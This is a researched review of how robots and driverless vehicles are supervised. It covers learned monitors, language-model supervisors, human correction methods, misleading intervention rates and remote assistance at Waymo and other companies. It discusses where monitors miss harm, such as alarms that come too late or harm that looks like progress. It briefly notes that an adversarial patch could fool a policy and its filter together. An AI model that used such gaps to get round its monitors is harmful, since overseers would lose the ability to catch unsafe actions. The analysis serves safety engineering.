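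Yang and colleagues report that unsafe events fell from 39.5% to 23.8% on rules from sources that the model had not seen in training. The 39.5% is the rate with monitors that the same model produced before they trained it for this job, so the drop measures the benefit of translating rules into monitors more accurately, not the benefit of having monitors at all. With monitors based on simple text patterns, the rate was 34.2%.

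A second test replayed 70 unsafe and 30 safe scenarios. LabGuard's monitors caught 41 of the unsafe ones and raised false alarms in 7 of the safe ones. With perfect translations, the monitors would have caught 54. The other 16 involved hazards that the system had no type of monitor for, such as reactions that give off heat.

In both tests, the simulator tracked what was in each container. A robot in a real laboratory would have to rely on labels or records, so even a correct rule about bleach wouldn't help if someone had poured bleach into an unlabelled bottle.

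### Language models as supervisors

A language model can also monitor the robot directly, much as the classifier in Claude Code checks a coding agent's commands. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) combines two kinds of monitor. One detects erratic behaviour by checking whether the robot's overlapping action chunks agree with each other, and the other uses a vision-language model to check whether the task is progressing. The second can detect a smooth movement that achieves nothing, but it takes longer. Google describes the latency of Gemini Robotics ER 2 only as less than a second, so a monitor that waits for each answer before starting the next check would make roughly one check a second, or somewhat more.

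*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such models can identify when to act. Its benchmark, ASIMOV-2.0, includes 287 short AI-generated videos based on hospital injury reports. For each video, the model must identify the last moment when an intervention could have prevented the injury. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers differed from those of human raters by 0.75 seconds on average and were within half a second in 56% of the videos.

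An error of 0.75 seconds isn't large for a judgement on which people also disagree somewhat, but a late answer is useless because the question asks for the last moment at which acting would still help. In 0.75 seconds, a robot moving at 1 m/s would travel 75 cm. The videos also show the scene becoming dangerous, whereas a live monitor would have to predict this. Smaller models, which are fast enough to run on a robot, generally scored lower on the benchmark. All these models date from September 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

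According to Hansen and Xu, Gemini Robotics ER 2 halts a humanoid when a person is nearby and lets it resume only once the area is clear. They report gains on a benchmark for detecting people, but their announcement doesn't include the robot's stopping time or how often the model misses someone. Without the stopping time, nobody can calculate the separation distance the robot needs. A simple distance sensor would probably trigger the stop sooner, although it could not distinguish a person from a chair.

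### Supervision that fails after it intervenes

*Body and Soul* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes RoboHarness-Zero, in which a vision-language model supervises a VLA on simulated household tasks and can intervene when the robot has trouble. The supervisor normally checks the robot after every eight seconds of simulated motion. If the robot has stopped making progress, the supervisor rewords the instruction. After two failed physical attempts, such as missed grasps, it can briefly take over the arm and then hand control back.

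In one case, the robot had to put a cucumber-peeling tool on a cutting board, but it picked up a knife. The supervisor told it to take the green-handled peeler, but it delivered the knife anyway. The supervisor then guided the gripper to the peeler, and the VLA finished the task.

With GPT-6 Astra as supervisor, the VLA's success rate over 200 scenes rose from 57.5% to 70.5%. When software instead repeated the original instruction every eight seconds, the rate was 56.5%, so the improvement depended on the supervisor's decisions. Under Astra's supervision, the VLA succeeded in 37 of the 85 scenes it had failed alone, but failed in 11 of the 115 where it had succeeded. It also failed in those 11 when software only repeated the instruction, so these failures are hard to attribute to the supervisor.

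The system was weakest at recovering after an intervention. In separate runs with another model, GPT-6.1 Sol, the supervisor intervened in 35 cases after the robot failed at a skill. The robot then completed the skill in 11 cases and did not in 22, and two were unclear. Astra seems to have done better, with 20 successes after 35 first interventions, though Shen and colleagues counted these cases differently. Some recoveries failed because the corrective grasp missed, and others because the VLA could not find the object after regaining control.

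Supervision can also make a good robot worse. If a robot succeeds in a share b of its tasks alone, and its supervisor rescues a share s of the failures, the supervisor has to preserve at least

r = 1 − s · (1 − b)/b

of the successes to avoid doing net harm. At Astra's rescue rate of 43.5%, a robot that already succeeds 95% of the time could afford to lose only about 2.3% of its successes.

The supervisor's slowness would be a serious problem outside a simulator. Waiting for the model's replies took 87% of the running time. Even if the replies were instant, Figure's dishwasher robot would perform about two actions between checks, which is enough time to break a glass.

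### Correct alarms that come too late

*RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) measures more directly whether an alarm is worth acting on. The researchers saved the complete state of a simulated robot at the end of each action chunk. They then restarted the simulation repeatedly from these saved states and compared the outcomes when the robot simply continued with those when it first carried out a scripted recovery. The script made the arm freeze, put down anything it was holding, and back away before trying again.

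In one set of 66 failed attempts, only 14 reached a saved point from which the robot had at least an even chance of succeeding if it continued. Adding the scripted recovery raised the number to 34. In the other 32, even a perfectly accurate alarm could not have helped, whether the robot continued or ran the script. The script did not always help. In a weakened version of the same model, it reduced the number of recoverable failures from 50 to 43 out of 51.

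In the 14 failures that the robot could have recovered from by continuing, its last chance to do so typically came at step 44 of 220. A monitor that checked for lack of progress raised its alarm at step 133 on average. Alarms at random moments would also usually have come too late, so part of the problem is that these attempts went wrong early.

False alarms have a price too, because each one interrupts an attempt that would have succeeded. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues calculate the highest false-alarm rate at which stopping and starting again still saves time. In simplified form, it is

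f* = p/(1 − p) · S/C,

where p is the share of attempts that fail, S the average saving per failed attempt and C the cost of interrupting a good one. For the progress monitor, p was 13.7%. Counting the cost of one reset as 1, S was about 0.08 and C about 1.24, which gives a limit of 1%. The monitor's actual false-alarm rate was 7.25%, so it cost more than it saved. Even an ideal monitor that recognised every failure at the first step could afford only 2.0% to 3.3%.

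These limits are much too strict for a robot that can hurt someone. Every failure in the study was a timeout, so missing one wasted only time. If each alarm also prevented damage worth one reset, the progress monitor's limit would rise to about 11% and its alarms would be worthwhile. If they prevented injuries, the limit would be far higher. But each alarm would have to come before the harm, and the robot would need a way to prevent it.

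### Harm that depends on meaning

The main objection to automatic checks is that they enforce only rules that someone can state and a sensor can measure, such as limits on distance, speed and force. A robot can hand a bread knife to a toddler slowly and gently enough to stay within its speed and force limits. A distance limit wouldn't prevent this either, because a robot must be allowed close to a person's hand to give them anything.

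*Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati, 2026) describes this as a trade-off between guardrails with broad coverage but weak enforcement and guardrails with strong enforcement but limited scope. The paper mainly discusses systems that talk with people, but the tests above fit its description. A barrier can strictly enforce a distance but does nothing else, whereas a vision-language model can consider almost any hazard but misses many. Tabbara and colleagues list harms that no fixed distance captures, such as spilling a liquid or putting a heavy object on a fragile surface. They also gave eleven vision-language models single images to judge, and the models only had to recognise that the robot had disturbed a particular object. The best model identified 56.4% of the violations, and two identified none.

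Supporters of layered checks can reply that no single layer has to catch everything. A slow model can help by changing the limits that a fast filter enforces, without having to stop the arm itself. Tabbara and colleagues cite an earlier navigation system in which a vision-language model updates the states that a filter must avoid. In a kitchen, a model that noticed a child could raise the gripper's minimum distance from 0.2 m to 0.6 m. With the filter from the earlier example, the highest approach speed at a distance of 1 m would fall from 1.6 to 0.8 m/s, and the new limit would apply to every later command.

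| Harm | Check that could prevent it | What the check needs |
|---|---|---|
| The gripper approaches a hand too fast | Barrier on distance and speed | A recent, accurate distance |
| The arm knocks over a bottle | Learned filter | A view that shows the gap between them |
| The robot pours acid into bleach | Compiled rule | The contents of the container |
| The robot takes a knife instead of a peeler | Language-model supervisor | Several seconds before the mistake does harm |
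| The robot hands a hot drink to a child | Human approval before the handover | A prompt that shows both the drink and the child |

This reply works for harms that develop slowly or that someone can foresee, but not for sudden harms that can be recognised only by understanding the scene. If a child grabs the handle of a pan of water while the robot is lifting it, a force sensor may register only a small tug, and a vision-language model may need a second to recognise the danger, by which time the water could already be spilling.

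The layers can also fail together. Tabbara and colleagues' filter uses part of π0.5 to interpret its camera images. If the robot also used π0.5 to move, a printed patch that caused errors in the model might cause errors in the filter too. A distance sensor that doesn't rely on the camera would not have this weakness.

Slowing the robot down near people would give the slower checks more time, but it wouldn't help unless the robot noticed the child before lifting the pan.

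## Studies of human corrections during robot operation

When automatic checks miss a mistake, a person can take over the robot and finish the movement. This protects the current task, and developers can use a recording of the correction to teach the robot what to do next time. When to step in depends on the purpose. A supervisor protecting a glass should step in before it slips, but developers also need examples of what to do after it has slipped.

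### Learning from the robot's own mistakes

A robot that learns only from demonstrations trains only on situations that a competent person gets into, but its own small errors lead it into others. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) describes how quickly these errors can compound. If a policy, the learned rule that picks each action, errs with probability ε in situations the demonstrator would meet, it can make as many as T²ε mistakes on average over a task of T steps. With an error rate of one in 1,000 and 100 steps, that is up to ten mistakes, compared with 0.1 if one error never led to another.

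Their remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation.

1. An expert demonstrates the task, and a first policy learns to copy the demonstrations.
2. The policy runs and gets into situations of its own making.
3. The expert gives the action that he or she would have taken in each of those situations.
4. The new examples join the old ones, a new policy trains on all of them, and the cycle repeats.

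After enough rounds, the extra cost compared with the expert is at most about uTε, where ε is now measured over the situations that the policies reach. The factor u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. It is small for a missed grasp, which a person can repeat in seconds. If the mistake breaks the glass, u can be as large as the cost of failing the whole task, and the advantage over plain copying disappears. Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a racing game and Super Mario Bros., where mistakes cause no physical damage.

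DAgger is awkward for human experts because the robot may not carry out the actions they give, so they steer without feeling the result. In *HG-DAgger*, Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) let the person decide when to take full control and when to hand it back. They added only the actions from these recoveries to the training set. They tested the method on a car weaving between parked cars, both in simulation and with a real car and simulated obstacles. In simulation, it learned faster and more steadily than DAgger, as measured by collisions and departures from the road.

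Kelly and colleagues add in a footnote that the method doesn't suit tasks where the expert cannot quickly recognise danger and react to it. Reaction times in laboratory tests suggest that many household accidents, such as a glass cracking in the gripper, happen too quickly for the expert to do so.

### A missed grasp

Suppose a robot closes its gripper two centimetres short of a glass. In every demonstration it was trained on, the next movement followed a firm grasp, so the robot lifts its empty gripper and swings towards the rack. It may hit another glass on the way, which would make the scene even less like its training data.

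1. The supervisor sees the empty gripper rise and takes over through a pair of hand-operated arms that the robot copies.
2. She backs the gripper away, opens it, grasps the glass and lifts it, which takes six seconds.
3. She hands back control, and the robot puts the glass in the rack.
4. Software stores the six seconds as 300 motion targets, at 50 a second, with the camera images that go with them.
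5. Developers retrain the model on the old demonstrations and the new recording.

If the supervisor steps in when the gripper misses a glass, the recording gives the model an example of backing away and trying again, which it can use the next time the gripper closes on nothing. If the supervisor waited until the glass tipped over, the recording would show only how to pick up a fallen glass.

### π∗0.6: corrections combined with practice

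Physical Intelligence's *π∗0.6* (2025) describes a vision-language-action model (VLA) that learns from demonstrations, corrections and its own attempts. The company regards corrections as useful for obvious mistakes but limited by a person's ability to intervene at the right moment and act well. It relies on the model's own practice to improve speed and consistency.

The accompanying paper, *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2026), explains how the model tells good practice from bad. A second network, the value function V, looks at the camera images and predicts how many steps remain until success, as a negative number. The software then scores each stretch of N steps by its advantage:

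A = −N + V(after) − V(before).

If the network predicts 400 remaining steps before a one-second, 50-step motion and 330 after it, the advantage is −50 − 330 + 400 = 20, so the motion saved 20 steps. If the prediction stays at 400, the advantage is −50. A failed attempt receives a large penalty. Training labels each motion "positive" or "negative" according to a threshold, and the robot later runs with the label always set to "positive".

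Amin and colleagues label every correction positive, whatever the value function predicts. They acknowledge that operators don't always act in the best way and that taking over can itself be disruptive.

The experiments used a two-armed robot. It practised assembling cardboard boxes in two rounds, each with 600 attempts without help and 360 in which an expert could step in. The number of boxes completed per hour fell after the first round, then doubled after the second. The robot folded and labelled about 90% of the boxes within ten minutes. It also improved at folding T-shirts and shorts over two rounds of 300 attempts each, without any corrections. Its success rate passed 90%, and its output per hour rose by 50%. In a stricter test, again without corrections, the robot learned to fold a shirt with its collar facing up in 97% of attempts.

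A robot can learn to avoid some mistakes without a person demonstrating the fix, as long as someone judges whether each attempt succeeded. Amin and colleagues found that the relative value of corrections and practice depended on the task, and that using both generally worked best. Other researchers are adapting the method. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) applies it to humanoids in shops and trains its value function on all three kinds of data.

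### ROVE: corrections of mixed quality

A person can take over a simple arm fairly smoothly, but a humanoid is harder to take over. *ROVE* (2026), from the humanoid maker XPENG, describes a procedure that needs two people. When a supervisor sees trouble coming, the software pauses the robot. An operator in a motion-capture suit and a virtual-reality headset then copies the robot's posture as closely as possible, and the supervisor switches control to the operator. A filter smooths the transition so the joints don't jerk.

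This works for a humanoid that can stand still in front of a whiteboard, but it would be far too slow for one about to drop a pan. The researchers also cut the pause from the recordings, so the training data omit how long the takeover took.

Even skilled operators hesitated at first, pulled back a hand or kept working from a bad position. *ROVE* therefore divides each recording into the robot's own attempt, an adaptation phase in which the operator gets used to the robot's position, and a recovery phase in which the task advances again. The value function receives a penalty of 500 steps at the end of the adaptation phase, so the hesitation counts as part of the failure. It also gives more weight to good outcomes than to bad ones from similar situations, so that it estimates what a good recovery could achieve instead of understating it by averaging over clumsy ones.

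| Task | Trials for each policy | Success at the start | Success after three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasing marks from a whiteboard | 20 | 45.0% | 80.0% |
| Putting bread into a toaster | 30 | 56.7% | 86.7% |

A robot trained with HG-DAgger, which copies every correction, did worse on both tasks than a robot trained only on demonstrations, and it often hesitated as the operators had. The timing of the penalty may matter too. On the whiteboard task, the robot succeeded in 65% of trials when the penalty came after the adaptation phase and 50% when it came at the start of the takeover, but that is a difference of only three trials out of 20.

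### Robots that request a takeover

In HG-DAgger, the supervisor has to spot every problem. In *ThriftyDAgger* (2021), the robot instead decides when to involve a person, based on how new and how risky its situation is and within a budget for human help. Such a robot can still ask for help very often. When sorting food, KnowNo asked a person to choose between actions, rather than take over, in 58% of steps.

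Past takeovers can help set the threshold at which a robot asks for human review. Kelly and colleagues trained several networks on the same task and used their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. They recorded the uncertainty each time a person took over, then set the threshold to the average of the last quarter of these values. They used the threshold only to assess the finished policy, but proposed that a car could hand control to a more cautious program once uncertainty passed it. If a supervisor habitually steps in late, the threshold could be too high, because uncertainty may have risen well above its level at the first mistake.

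### What people correct, and how well

Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) studied the corrections themselves in *Q-OIL*. Eight people experienced in remote control each supervised a simulated arm as it learned three tasks. They watched two camera views and could take over with a desktop controller called a SpaceMouse. The 24 runs totalled about 200,000 steps, and people controlled the arm for roughly a fifth of them.

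Teegavarapu and colleagues judged the corrections by training a reference policy for each task and using it to estimate how long success would take after any action. The robot's action at the moment of a takeover was usually no worse than its actions at other times. The difference was that the robot had made little progress over the preceding steps. In held-out data, a rule based on stalled progress identified 60.6% of the takeovers. But only 17.5% of the moments it flagged were real takeovers, compared with 8.4% for random guesses, so the rule leaves much of people's timing unexplained.

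The finding is also partly a result of the set-up. Participants stepped in when they judged that the robot was failing or making too little progress, and the simulated tasks involved no people the arm could hurt.

The human action was better than the robot's in 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, depending on the participant. On average, people's actions during corrections implied 3.16 times as many steps to success as the best action, compared with 1.91 times for ordinary demonstrations. In 30.1% of corrections, the robot ended up further from success than when the person took over.

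These figures measure speed towards the goal, so a person who moved the arm slowly around an obstacle would score badly even if the detour was sensible. People could also only move the arm in three directions and open or close the gripper, so the interface may have caused some of the clumsiness.

Q-OIL, the learning method in the paper, uses a person's corrections as suggestions of actions to try. It adds a small bonus to the person's actions but stops the bonus from spreading to the steps before the takeover. Otherwise the robot could learn to value situations in which it got stuck, because help followed. A two-armed robot trained with Q-OIL put a bottle into a backpack's side pocket in 50% of 30 attempts, while a method that partly copied corrections never completed the task. Training with Q-OIL took 17 takeovers instead of 36.

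### How late corrections distort learning

Supervisors may be distracted, or may wait to see whether the robot recovers. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, model this with a threshold α. The supervisor takes over when

c(t − w) + … + c(t) > α,

where c is the cost of the error at each step and w the number of recent steps that the supervisor considers. An attentive person has a low α, and a distracted or trusting one has a high α.

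Zhu and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid with HG-DAgger on three equally sized sets of corrections to isolate the effect of delay. A program served as the expert because people cannot steer a simulated humanoid.

| Delay of the corrections | Reward (higher is better) | Early terminations (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 4,165 | 2.14 |
| Average | 3,714 | 4.33 |
| High | 3,343 | 6.69 |

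The humanoid learned less about avoiding the original error when corrections came late. The study's method, Learning from Delayed Intervention (LfDI), has four stages meant to make up for this loss.

1. After each takeover, the supervisor rates how late it was, from 1 (the robot had made a minor mistake) to 4 (it had already crashed, or nobody could have prevented the crash).
2. The software compares a stretch that led to a takeover with one that did not. If the supervisor's threshold was at least as high in the first stretch as in the second, the first must contain more error.
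3. A cost model learns from many such pairs. It sets the probability that stretch i is worse than stretch j to e^(C_i) / (e^(C_i) + e^(C_j)), where C is the total estimated cost of a stretch. It also learns from expert actions with deliberate errors added.
4. The policy learns to copy the corrections and to avoid costly actions everywhere, including in the steps before a takeover.

In the main tests, people supervised a simulated car. On a busy motorway, 34% of runs ended in a crash or off the road with LfDI, compared with 85% with HG-DAgger, and the car drove only slightly more slowly with LfDI. When the ratings of lateness were less accurate, LfDI's share rose to 58%. The gain was much smaller at a junction, where 40% of runs ended this way with LfDI and 45% with HG-DAgger.

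LfDI did not fully compensate for late corrections. With the high-delay corrections, it reduced the humanoid's early terminations to 3.99, still nearly twice the figure for HG-DAgger with prompt corrections. It also depends on supervisors being able to tell how late they were, which they cannot do for errors they never noticed.

### Harm that looks like progress

A robot may carry a bread knife past a child while moving smoothly towards the drawer. A supervisor who watches for stalls has no reason to step in, and a value function that counts the remaining steps would rate the movement as good. If the knife reaches the drawer, the attempt counts as a success, and the robot's next version may learn to take the same path.

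Treating the lack of a takeover as approval makes this worse. EIL, an earlier method that Zhu and colleagues tested, assumes that situations that don't lead to a takeover are good. On the motorway, where supervisors often stepped in late, every EIL run ended in a crash or off the road. EIL did better than HG-DAgger at a roundabout, so the lack of a takeover is sometimes informative, but it is a poor way to learn about harm that nobody noticed.

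Developers can reduce the problem by changing what people look for. In Kelly and colleagues' study, drivers took over when the car entered a situation they considered unsafe, whether or not it was making progress. In Amin and colleagues' study, raters inspected boxes for damage before counting an attempt as successful. In a kitchen, raters could fail any attempt in which a blade came within half a metre of a person. Someone would have to think of that rule beforehand, and the raters would need a camera view that showed the person.

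### What a falling intervention rate means

Developers often treat a drop in interventions as a sign that the robot has improved. Kelly and colleagues collected fewer corrections in their last round and attributed this to the car's ability to stay out of trouble. In Zhu and colleagues' model, however, the intervention rate falls if the robot makes smaller errors or if the supervisor's threshold for intervening rises. They built into their tests the assumption that this threshold rises as people come to trust the robot, but did not measure whether it does.

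Suppose a robot makes 40 errors a week and its supervisor corrects 30 of them. Later, the supervisor makes only 15 corrections a week.

| | At first | Later, if the robot has improved | Later, if the supervisor is less attentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| Share corrected | 75% | 75% | 37.5% |
| Interventions | 30 | 15 | 15 |
| Uncorrected errors | 10 | 5 | 25 |

The intervention rate halves in both cases, but the number of uncorrected errors halves in one and rises to 2.5 times its old level in the other. The intervention rate could also fall because the supervisor has stopped making needless corrections. In Jiang and colleagues' tunnel experiment, people with more experience gave the robot longer to recover and got better results.

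The most direct way to separate these explanations is to have a second person count the errors in a random sample of recordings, including those without interventions. That person should not know when the supervisor stepped in. Developers could also keep an old version of the software and mix it with the new one without telling the supervisor which is running. If interventions fall for the unchanged version too, the supervisor's behavior has changed. Developers could also measure the time from the first visible error to the takeover, since growing delays suggest lower attention or greater trust. Finally, they could plant harmless errors, such as having the robot reach for the wrong cup, and see whether the supervisor intervenes.

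Some developers already report a second measure alongside interventions. Physical Intelligence found that adding data from the robot maker Weave to a model's training cut interventions per load of laundry by 50% and repeated missed grasps by 42%. Missed grasps don't depend on the supervisor's attention, so the drop supports the view that the robot improved, but it doesn't show whether the robot became safer around people. The same uncertainty applies to intervention counts from commercial fleets.

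Rare harms are the hardest to check for. If a robot does something dangerous in one task out of 1,000, a reviewer would have to watch about 3,000 tasks to have a 95% chance of seeing it. At four minutes a task, that is about 200 hours of recordings.

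## Observations of remotely supervised robots and driverless vehicles

Waymo's driverless taxis cover more than four million miles a week, so they encounter rare situations that a research group might need years to see. Their software also steers and brakes far too often for a person to approve each action. The largest body of experience with supervising fast machines therefore comes from driverless vehicles, while experience with home humanoids has only begun to accumulate.

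### Driving, answering questions and watching

Companies use "human oversight" for three quite different jobs.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the next movement | Does a person review it before it happens? |
|---|---|---|
| Remote driving | The person | No, the person produces the movement and nobody else checks it |
| Remote assistance | The machine | Sometimes, if the machine proposes a plan and waits for approval |
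| Watching with a stop button | The machine | No, the person reacts to what the machine is already doing |

In a forthcoming essay, the law professor Matthew Wansley distinguishes advising a vehicle remotely from driving it remotely in real time, but considers both safety-critical. His abstract, posted in Legal Theory Blog's *Wansley on Backroom Drivers* (2026), lists four risks: a slow or broken connection, a surge in requests, a person who misunderstands the vehicle's situation, and fatigue. By the time it appeared, Waymo had already had a surge in requests from its cars, and a person had given at least one of them a wrong answer.

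### The people who drive NEO

NEO, a $20,000 home humanoid from the company 1X, relies heavily on remote operators, who wear virtual-reality headsets and control the robot while watching through its cameras. When the Wall Street Journal tested NEO in October 2025, an operator carried out every task (DroneXL, 2025). 1X's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, admitted that people would do most of the work at first, according to the Jerusalem Post.

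Mielnik (2026), in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*, expected operators to steer the first robots in American homes, due at the end of 2026. In October, Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026) described a robot that was already on sale but worked under an operator's control. 1X's website, quoted by The NESS (2025), says that NEO "works autonomously by default" and that owners can schedule a "1X Expert" for chores it doesn't know. This is consistent with Компьютерра's description if NEO knows very few chores.

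Owners use an app to decide when an operator may take control and for which tasks. This approval gate applies to a whole session. Someone who books an hour of tidying approves the visit and the job, but nobody approves how the operator picks up a particular vase. The operator can drive only one robot at a time, so remote operation takes as much labour as doing the chore by hand, or more if the robot is slow.

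Network delay matters a lot in remote driving, but public figures for NEO's delay and accounts of what it does if the connection drops during a task are hard to find. 1X does limit the possible damage. According to Road to VR's *In-home Helper Robot ‘NEO’ Uses Remote VR Operators to Help with Chores*, the robot can't pick up hot, sharp or very heavy things. It can also stop and wait more safely when it isn't holding something like a pan of hot oil.

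The app can also keep NEO out of certain rooms and blur people in the operator's view. Blurring protects the family's privacy, but it may hide details the operator needs, such as a child's fingers on the edge of a drawer.

Other makers depend on remote operators too. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* reports that the Chinese company Unitree has told customers that most tasks will require remote operation, partly to train the robots. The Robot Report suggests that 1X should sell NEO as a way for people to work remotely in homes, hotels and care facilities. A person would then choose every movement, so nobody would need to approve a fast machine's actions, but the robot would lose most of its autonomy.

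### One Waymo agent for about 43 cars

In Waymo's remote assistance system, the software drives the car at all times and contacts a human agent when it meets something ambiguous. Agents wait in a pool rather than watching particular cars. Each agent answers one request, usually in seconds, and then returns to the pool. Agents may only have to confirm whether a passenger has left the car or whether the interior is clean, or they may have to provide a path around an obstacle.

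Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars and more than 400,000 rides a week. That is one agent for about 43 cars, although not every car is on the road at once. On ordinary days, Waymo evidently manages a fan-out similar to the 49 robots per person that looked hard to believe in the dishwasher example, because its agents don't have to notice trouble themselves.

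The figures also set an upper limit on the human help each ride gets. Seventy people on duty around the clock provide about 42 million seconds of attention a week, or 106 seconds per ride. The true figure must be lower, since agents spend some of their time waiting and some agents deal with crashes and the police. The limit is still loose, because agents could answer several short questions on every ride without exceeding it.

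More detail comes from the companies' replies to Senator Edward Markey, who wrote to seven developers of driverless vehicles in February 2026. His office published the replies as one file, which opens with a letter from the driverless-truck company Aurora, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026). Waymo wrote that a car gets an answer from an agent in "a matter of seconds" on average. According to the company, the software keeps driving and making its own decisions while it waits, and it resolves the "vast majority" of its questions before an agent replies.

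Waymo's cars can continue without an answer to most of their requests for advice, which Waymo presents as evidence that the cars are autonomous. Most requests therefore don't work as approval gates. The software can also reject or postpone advice. In one example from Waymo, a car delayed taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to cross it.

Waymo says that nobody has ever driven its cars remotely. It does have a tool that lets an agent move a stopped car forward at 2 mph to get it out of a lane on a fast road, but as of February 2026 agents had used it only in training.

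### What other companies allow

The other six companies divide the work in different ways. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026), a report based on the letters and follow-up questions, compiles the network delays.

| Company | What the remote person may do | One-way network delay | What the vehicle does without an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Answer questions, suggest a path | Median 150 ms from the US, 250 ms from abroad | Keeps making its own decisions, and pulls over if it can't keep a stable connection |
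| Motional | Approve the car's plan or suggest another | 300 ms to the agent, 80 ms back | Stays stopped in a safe position |
| May Mobility | Approve or suggest choices outside the car's pre-approved behaviour | 100–140 ms, at worst 500 ms | Not stated |
| Zoox | Assess the scene, suggest a path | At worst 333 ms | Can pull over by itself |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | 200 ms | Comes to a safe state if it loses the connection |
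| Aurora | Give a truck information or advice | Not disclosed | Makes a safe manoeuvre, such as leaving the motorway |
| Tesla | Change the route or path and, as a last resort, drive | Not disclosed | Not stated |

Motional's system comes closest to a true approval gate. The car stops, describes the situation and proposes a plan, and an agent approves the plan or suggests another. The software checks the surroundings again just before the car moves, and keeps it stopped if something is in the way. A household robot would need the same kind of automatic recheck after a slow approval. May Mobility's cars reject expired commands, which protects against approvals that arrive after the scene has changed.

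Tesla is the only one of the seven that says its remote staff may drive a car. They may do so only in rare cases when other remedies have failed, starting at no more than 2 mph, and the car limits them to 10 mph. The low limit makes delay less dangerous. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a 300 ms delay can make remote driving unsafe. In that time a car travels about 1.3 metres at 10 mph and 8 metres at 60 mph.

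Markey's office also criticises Waymo because its signals take two-thirds longer to travel from the Philippines, where half its agents work, than from the United States. The extra delay is only a tenth of a second each way. A person who takes several seconds to understand a scene adds far more delay, so total response time is a better measure for remote assistance. No company gave an exact figure for it.

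None of these companies relies on remote staff to watch each vehicle continuously and stop it in time. Zoox's staff monitor the fleet but get involved with a particular car only when it sends a request for help. Markey's office notes that some companies, including Motional, typically also have a separate person in the car to supervise it.

Remote staff couldn't have prevented a collision in Santa Monica, where a Waymo car travelling at 17 mph hit a student pedestrian, who reported minor injuries. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board, the car braked by itself, and an agent in Michigan called the emergency services after the impact. Waymo says requests for help aren't meant for avoiding collisions.

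### A wrong answer about a school bus

The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of a Waymo car that stopped for a school bus loading children in Austin, Texas, on January 12, 2026. The bus had its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended, and the car was the first oncoming vehicle to stop. The car then sent a remote agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the arms were still out. Nobody was hurt.

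In this case, a human reviewed the action before the car took it, while the car was stopped, and the question had a clear answer. The agent worked in Michigan, so overseas staffing can't explain the mistake. The bus was standing still, so a normal network delay probably can't either, although investigators haven't yet determined the cause. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, four of them before the agent replied. An agent who saw them might have taken that as a sign that the bus wasn't loading.

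The case also shows a weakness in the companies' main safety argument. All seven say that their software would ignore dangerous advice, and Markey's office cites the bus as a reason to doubt this. The software can reject a path that runs into a cyclist because its own sensors detect the cyclist. But it requests help interpreting a scene when its own interpretation is uncertain, so it may have no good grounds for rejecting a wrong answer. A household robot that requested help identifying a white tablet as the right medicine would be just as dependent on the reply.

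The software alone wasn't reliable either. The Austin school district reported that Waymo cars had passed stopped school buses several times, and in December 2025 the company recalled 3,067 vehicles to update their software.

### When many cars ask at once

On a Saturday in December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and switched off traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask an agent to confirm. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. It adds that a spike in requests caused a backlog and slow answers added to congestion in some places. The company eventually paused the service and told the cars to park.

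With n agents, the queue condition for a single reviewer becomes λ · s < n. If each request takes 30 seconds, 70 agents can answer 140 a minute. If 500 cars sent requests within the same minute, the last would wait about three and a half minutes, even if every agent were free and qualified. Staffing for an ordinary day assumes that cars need help at different times, but a power cut causes the same problem for all of them at once.

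Philip Koopman, a self-driving safety expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. The cars also blocked each other. According to a comment from Stanford CIS, clearing such a jam can require moving certain cars first, which is difficult if remote assistance treats each car separately.

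Waymo responded by giving its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". It said the confirmation requests dated from its early deployment, when it was being especially cautious. The change makes sense if the cars handle dark signals well, but Waymo didn't report how often agents had answered no. Another option, described by Zoox, is to put fewer cars on the road when its remote staff are too busy.

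### From roads to kitchens

Driverless taxis have shown that one person can support dozens of fast machines if they can drive, wait and pull over without help. A household robot would need equivalent abilities before its owner could rely on the same arrangement.

Remote supervision is easier on roads than in homes because traffic law specifies what a car should do at a stop sign, and many difficult situations, such as lane closures, fall into known types. Waymo can therefore train human agents for each type of request and test them on recordings of real events. Household tasks are more open-ended, and the right answer often depends on things only the family knows, such as whether a cup belongs to the grandfather or the toddler.

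A stopped car is usually stable, but it can be a hazard in a fast lane or in front of a fire engine, so Waymo and Tesla have ways to move one a short distance. A waiting humanoid robot still has to balance, possibly while carrying something. But a small, slow robot that carries only laundry can do much less damage than a car.

### What companies keep to themselves

All seven companies refused to tell the senator how often their vehicles need help. Waymo said the raw number does not matter for judging its software, and treats it as a trade secret. Without that number, outsiders cannot tell whether a ratio of one agent to 43 cars is possible because the software rarely needs help or because the agents answer very quickly.

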